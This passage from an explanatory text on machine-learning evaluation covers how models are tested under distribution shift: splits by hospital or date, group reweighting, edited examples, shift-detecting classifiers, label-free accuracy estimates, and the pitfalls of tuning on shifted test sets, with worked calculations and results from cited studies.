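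Hardt is more doubtful about language-model benchmarks that combine many tasks, because the ranking can depend on how one combines the results. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average rank on three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two tasks and loses to it on the third, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Two more models then join and take the last two places on the first two tasks, but finish between B and A on the third, which moves A to fourth on that task. A's average rank becomes 2 and B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead although neither model's answers have changed.

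## Tests that can reveal what a held-out set misses

A random split usually puts records from the same hospital, person or week in both the training and the test data. If each record includes a hospital name or a date, developers can split the data by hospital or date instead, without collecting anything new.

### Splits by place and time

To estimate performance in a new hospital, developers train a model on all their hospitals but one, test it on the remaining one, and repeat this for every hospital. The guide *Developing clinical prediction models* calls this internal-external validation and advises training the final model on all the data afterwards. The test can reveal that a model relies on traces of particular hospitals.

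*Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models* tested models for respiratory infections on hospitals left out of training, using data from seven hospitals in Sichuan, China. The main score was macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare and common pathogens equal weight. It averaged 0.107 in the left-out hospitals, 31% lower than in ordinary internal validation, and ranged from 0.049 to 0.140. All seven hospitals follow the same surveillance and laboratory procedures, so a hospital elsewhere could differ more. Because the scores vary so much, the average is also a poor predictor of the score at an eighth hospital, and adding patients from the same seven would hardly improve the prediction. Baygin and colleagues warn that estimates from only a few centres are very uncertain.

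Which data to leave out of training depends on what will be new when the model is used. *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models* (2026) leaves out either a whole state, to simulate using the model in a new region, or a single date across all states, to simulate using it in the next storm.

A split by date trains on earlier records and tests on later ones. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) compared six models from two families on per-second records from a Canadian coast guard ship. A random split puts the neighbours of nearly every test record in the training data, so a model only has to fill in gaps of a few seconds. Every model's training and test scores were close under random splits, but under a split by date they diverged sharply for the models built from many decision trees, and the ranking of the two families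 reversed.

A split by date can leave records from the same hard drive or loan on both sides of the cut. In *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, Hendel (2026) found this overlap for 95% of drives and 75% of mortgages. When Hendel kept the test records fixed and replaced some of the training records with earlier ones from the tested drives or loans, the AUC rose by about 0.04 in both cases. The higher AUC is fair if the model will make predictions about drives or loans it already has records for, but it overstates performance on new ones.

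Splitting data by date can also fill the test set with unusual cases. *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* (2026) used only finished clinical trials. Of the trials that had started recently, only the short ones had finished, so a split by start date would have filled the test set with short, small trials. The researchers split the trials by completion date instead.

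Finally, one cut-off date gives only one sample of the future. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) predicted which lines of software developers would delete first. Its model ranked pairs of lines correctly 83% of the time when the data was split by file and 72% when it was split forward in time. But across five cut-off dates, the forward-in-time accuracy ranged from 55% to 72%, depending on which projects were removing code.

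### Accuracy by group and reweighting

Measuring accuracy separately for each group exposes failures that an average hides, as on Waterbirds. It requires a group label for every test example, so it works only for groups that somebody has recorded, and each group must contain enough examples.

If developers know the mix of groups in deployment, they can reweight these accuracies by the new shares, as in the earlier calculation, to forecast overall accuracy. Let q′_d be the share of group d in deployment, and let A_d be the accuracy measured on the n_d test examples from that group. The standard error of the forecast is

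SE = √(Σ q′_d²·A_d(1 − A_d)/n_d).

The earlier bird classifier is 97% accurate in the common group and 60% accurate in the rare one. If the mix shifts from 95% common and 5% rare to an even split, its forecast accuracy is the average of the two, 78.5%. A test set of 1,000 examples from the original mix contains about 950 from the common group and 50 from the rare one, which gives standard errors of 0.6 and 6.9 points. The forecast therefore has a standard error of 3.5 points and a 95% interval of about 72% to 85%. A random sample of about 140 labelled examples from deployment would be equally precise.

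Collecting another 450 examples from the rare group would reduce the standard error to 1.1 points. Random sampling from the old source would take 9,000 more examples to reach the same standard error.

Reweighting the test examples measures only the effect of a change in the mix of groups, and it can't account for a group that has no examples in the test set.

### Edited examples

In an edited test, the tester changes one feature of each example and keeps the label, then measures accuracy on the edited examples or counts how often the model changes its answer. If we swap red and green in the coloured digits, a model that uses the colour rule changes every answer, and a model that uses the shape rule changes none.

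A drop in accuracy after an edit doesn't always mean that the model used the edited feature to choose its answer. Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of colour change on networks that classified digits. In one experiment, colour carried no information about the digit, but the test digits had colours that were missing from the training data. Average accuracy fell from 93.9% on ordinary held-out images to 37.9%. In the other, certain colours went with certain digits in training, and the test changed the pairing. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 0.3%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. Only the second result shows that the networks used colour to identify the digits, since the first drop may have happened because the colours were unfamiliar. An edit should therefore use values of the feature that appear in the training data.

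Another kind of edit puts two features in conflict. Geirhos and colleagues show a picture with a cat's shape and an elephant's skin texture, and standard networks classify it as an elephant. People can take the same test, so the networks' answers can be compared with theirs.

Tests made by editing examples cover only the features someone thought to change. An edit may also leave visible traces or change the correct answer, as removing "not" from a sentence can. And the score when every example is edited doesn't predict performance in a deployment where the feature changes only occasionally.

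Geirhos and colleagues propose three conditions for a good test on shifted data, whether edited or collected:

1. The test data must clearly differ in distribution from the training data, although people need not be able to see the difference.
2. There must be a well-defined correct solution. A network trained on photographs has no right answer for white noise.
3. Most current models must struggle with the test.

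The third condition directs effort towards unsolved problems and requires researchers to replace the tests as models improve. It also makes the tests a biased sample of shifts, like WILDS. A hospital that wants to know how a model will perform on its new scanner should run the test even if most models would pass.

### A classifier that looks for a shift

Developers often have plenty of new inputs from deployment but no labels for them. They can still check whether these inputs differ from the test data:

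1. Mix the test inputs with the deployment inputs.
2. Label each one by its source.
3. Train a classifier to predict the source, and measure its AUC on examples kept out of its training.

An AUC near 0.5 means this classifier detected no difference. In *Machine Learning Q and AI*, Raschka (2024) describes the same procedure for comparing training and test data and calls it adversarial validation. For tabular data, he suggests removing features one at a time to find those responsible for the difference.

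A detected difference does not necessarily reduce a model's accuracy. If a new scanner prints the date in the corner of every image, the classifier can identify the source perfectly, but a diagnostic model that ignores the corner loses no accuracy. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) make the same point about company databases in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. A fault that empties a whole group of columns may have little effect on a model, while slightly outdated values in another column may harm it considerably.

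How easily a classifier can recognise records from the same unit, such as one drive or one patient, is also an unreliable guide to how much sharing units between training and test data inflates a model's score. Hendel trained classifiers to recognise whether two records came from the same unit. Their AUC was 1.000 for hard drives and 0.993 for intensive-care records with gaps filled by the last measurement. Yet sharing units raised the prediction model's AUC by 0.045 for the drives and 0.120 for the patients.

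An AUC of 0.5 does not rule out a drop in accuracy either. Recht and colleagues' network did only slightly better than chance at distinguishing CIFAR-10.1 from the old test images, but every model was less accurate on the new ones. Comparing inputs also cannot detect a pure concept shift, which changes the right answers but not the inputs.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Other methods try to estimate the new accuracy itself from unlabelled inputs. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use the model's confidence:

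1. Compute the model's confidence on each labelled held-out example from the old distribution.
2. Find the threshold at which the share of examples above it equals the model's accuracy.
3. Apply this threshold to the unlabelled deployment inputs. The share above it is the estimated accuracy.

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 held-out examples right, and its confidence is above 0.7 on 900 of the 1,000. If its confidence is above 0.7 on 780 of 1,000 deployment inputs, its estimated accuracy on those inputs is 78%.

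Garg and colleagues compared this method with simpler ones. One estimates accuracy as the model's average confidence. Another trains two networks on the same data with different random choices and estimates the error rate as the share of inputs on which they disagree. The table gives the average error of each method's estimates in percentage points.

| Shift | Average confidence | Disagreement | Confidence threshold |
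|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, new test images | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shift | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Living things, same subtypes as in training | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

The threshold gave the best estimates on every row, but they were still off by 11 to 18 points when the classes contained subtypes missing from training. These errors matter because unfamiliar cases are a main reason for wanting an estimate.

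*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) adjusts confidence separately for each class, since models are often overconfident to different degrees on rare and common classes. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) combines confidence with how widely the predictions spread over the classes. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains a second model on many labelled datasets to predict accuracy from measures of shift. This assumes that the next shift will resemble the shifts in those datasets.

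Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If the relation between inputs and labels can change in any way, the same unlabelled inputs are compatible with the model getting every answer right or every answer wrong. Garg and colleagues prove that one can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if the old data, the new inputs and the assumptions about the shift together determine P′(y | x). Since P′(y | x) also determines the best possible classifier, estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding that classifier.

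Even the choice between two standard assumptions can matter. The earlier tumour detector, for example, finds 90% of tumours and clears 80% of healthy samples. On the balanced test set, it raises an alarm for 55% of samples and has an accuracy of 85%. Suppose that in deployment it raises an alarm for only 21.4% of samples. For simplicity, suppose also that there are only two kinds of input, samples that trigger an alarm and samples that don't.

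Under label shift, the fall in alarms means that only 2% of the samples contain a tumour, and accuracy is 80.2%. Under covariate shift, each kind of image is as likely to contain a tumour as before. Alarms are then still right 81.8% of the time and clearances 88.9%, so accuracy is

0.214 × 81.8% + 0.786 × 88.9% = 87.4%.

The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, but accuracy has fallen by 5 points in one and risen by 2 in the other. A few labels would be enough to distinguish the cases, because 82% of the alarms are correct under covariate shift and only 8% under label shift.

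Leest and colleagues demonstrated the problem using a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music service. They simulated a real fall in listening, a database fault that recorded zero activity for half the customers, and both together. Reweighting assumes that the customers changed, while optimal transport assumes that only the recorded values changed and matches new records to old labelled ones. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1.

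| What changed | Assuming no change in F1 | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only under its own assumption. When both things changed, assuming that performance had stayed the same would have been better. Leest and colleagues therefore monitor the database for faults, reproduce any fault they find on old labelled data, and account for changes in the customers separately. This generally improved the estimates in their simulations, but it works only if somebody has already set up monitoring for the part of the database that fails.

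### Looking for overfitting with the old test set

Detecting adaptive overfitting normally requires a second test set. In *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019) devised a test that uses only the model and the original test images. It relies on the idea that a photograph shifted by a few pixels could just as easily have been in the test set as the unshifted one.

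1. For each test image that the model gets right, try shifts of up to five pixels. If any shifted version makes the model err, replace the image with the one on which it errs most confidently.
2. Leave the images that the model already gets wrong unchanged.
3. Compute the error rate again, but count each mistake as 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of neighbouring images that step 1 would turn into the same picture.

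Suppose a photograph has four equally likely versions and the model misclassifies one of them. Step 1 turns the other three into the misclassified one, so n is 3 and the mistake counts as 1/4. The weighted error rate for this photograph is then 1/4 whichever version is in the test set. If the model is independent of the test set, the ordinary error rate also averages 1/4 over many test sets. But if developers have tuned the model until it classifies the version in the test set correctly, the ordinary error rate is 0 and the weighted one is still 1/4. A large difference between the two rates is therefore evidence of overfitting.

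On ImageNet's 1.27 million training images, the test detected a VGG16 network's dependence on them with more than 99.999% confidence. On the test images, it found no sign of dependence, with a p-value of 0.96 for the VGG16 network and 1 for 120 ResNet-50 networks taken together. (Evidence of overfitting would be a p-value near zero.)

This is weak evidence that the networks had not overfitted. Werpachowski and colleagues acknowledge that when the test used only about as many training images as there are test images, it also missed the overfitting to the training images. The Kaggle competitions and the new ImageNet test set are more informative. Werpachowski and colleagues' method doesn't work on MNIST or CIFAR-10, because the objects are centred and a shifted picture is therefore not as likely as the original. It detects only dependence on the test images, not reliance on a spurious feature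 or a distribution shift.

### Tuning on shifted test sets

A shifted test set loses much of its value once developers tune on it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*) compared nine training methods on seven datasets, each with several conditions, such as photographs and cartoons. They trained on all the conditions but one and tested on the remaining one. For each method, they tried 20 random settings and chose among them using either held-out data from the training conditions or a sample from the test condition.

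| Accuracy in the test condition | Settings chosen on training conditions | Settings chosen on test condition |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, ordinary training | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| Coloured digits, invariant risk minimization | 51.8 | 70.2 |
| All seven datasets, ordinary training | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| All seven datasets, invariant risk minimization | 66.0 | 69.2 |

Selecting models on data from the test condition moved invariant risk minimization from eighth to second of the nine methods and raised its score on the coloured digits by 18 points.

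Luck with particular test images can't explain this gain, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings on 20% of the data from the test condition and measured accuracy on the other 80%. Choosing settings this way instead lets developers learn what kind of shift the model will face. A rule such as the Ladder limits how much they learn about individual examples, but they would still learn which settings suit the shift. The final score then measures how well a model handles a shift it was prepared for, and is little evidence of how well it would handle an unforeseen shift.

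Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider results valid for benchmarking if the model was tuned on the test condition, and *HAROOD* (2025) likewise reports such results with a warning about leaked information. The practice continues in *PEER pressure* (2025), and *Moment Alignment* (2025) defends it on the grounds that nobody would deploy a model without first checking it on at least a little data from the new condition. That defence is reasonable if users will have labelled data from the new condition and the paper reports how it chose the model's settings, but it doesn't support claims about conditions from which no data are available.

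Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, argue that pretraining on ImageNet's labels may also leak information about the test condition before developers start tuning. They recommend using several test conditions. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) advises using a test set once per project and replacing it from time to time.

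### Fresh labelled samples from use

The most direct check after release is to draw a random sample of the cases the system has handled, label them and compute the accuracy. This requires no assumption about the type of shift, and the guarantee for a fixed model applies again. With 400 cases and 80% accuracy, the 95% interval is about ±4 points. Two monthly samples of that size can easily differ by 5 points by chance, so detecting a slow decline requires larger samples or several months.

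The sample must be random. If a clinic confirms the diagnosis only when the model raises an alarm, the labelled cases will not include the tumours it missed. Labels may also arrive late. Leest and colleagues point out that a lender learns of a default only months after granting the loan. Until then, developers may have only estimates made without labels. Once developers use a sample to retrain the model or choose a new one, they need another sample to test the result.

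In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) retested unchanged models almost three years after collecting the training data. The models use a smartphone's magnetic sensor to locate a person in an old silver mine. Each recording yields many overlapping stretches of data, and a random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set. On a scale from 0 to 1, the random split overstated performance by 0.14 compared with tests on a new phone and by 0.41 compared with tests on a new person.

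For the retest, a person whose recordings had never been used for training walked through the accessible part of the mine with a phone model released after the first recordings. That part contained 42 of the 95 original classes, most of which combined a section of the mine with a walking direction. Platte and colleagues had repeated the training 299 times with the same settings. Counting only predictions of classes that were still accessible, the model's precision was at least 0.39 in 95% of these runs, compared with 0.024 for guessing. They report this lower limit instead of the average because a user receives the model from a single run. With another configuration, the average was well above chance, but the worst 5% of runs were far below it.

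The models therefore still worked to some extent, but the retest doesn't show what made them worse. The original location markers were gone, and the researchers had to reconstruct their positions from plans, so some apparent errors may come from shifted boundaries between neighbouring sections. The phone, the person and the date also changed together. Carrying one of the original phones on the same walk would have helped separate the effect of the new phone from the effects of the person and the date.
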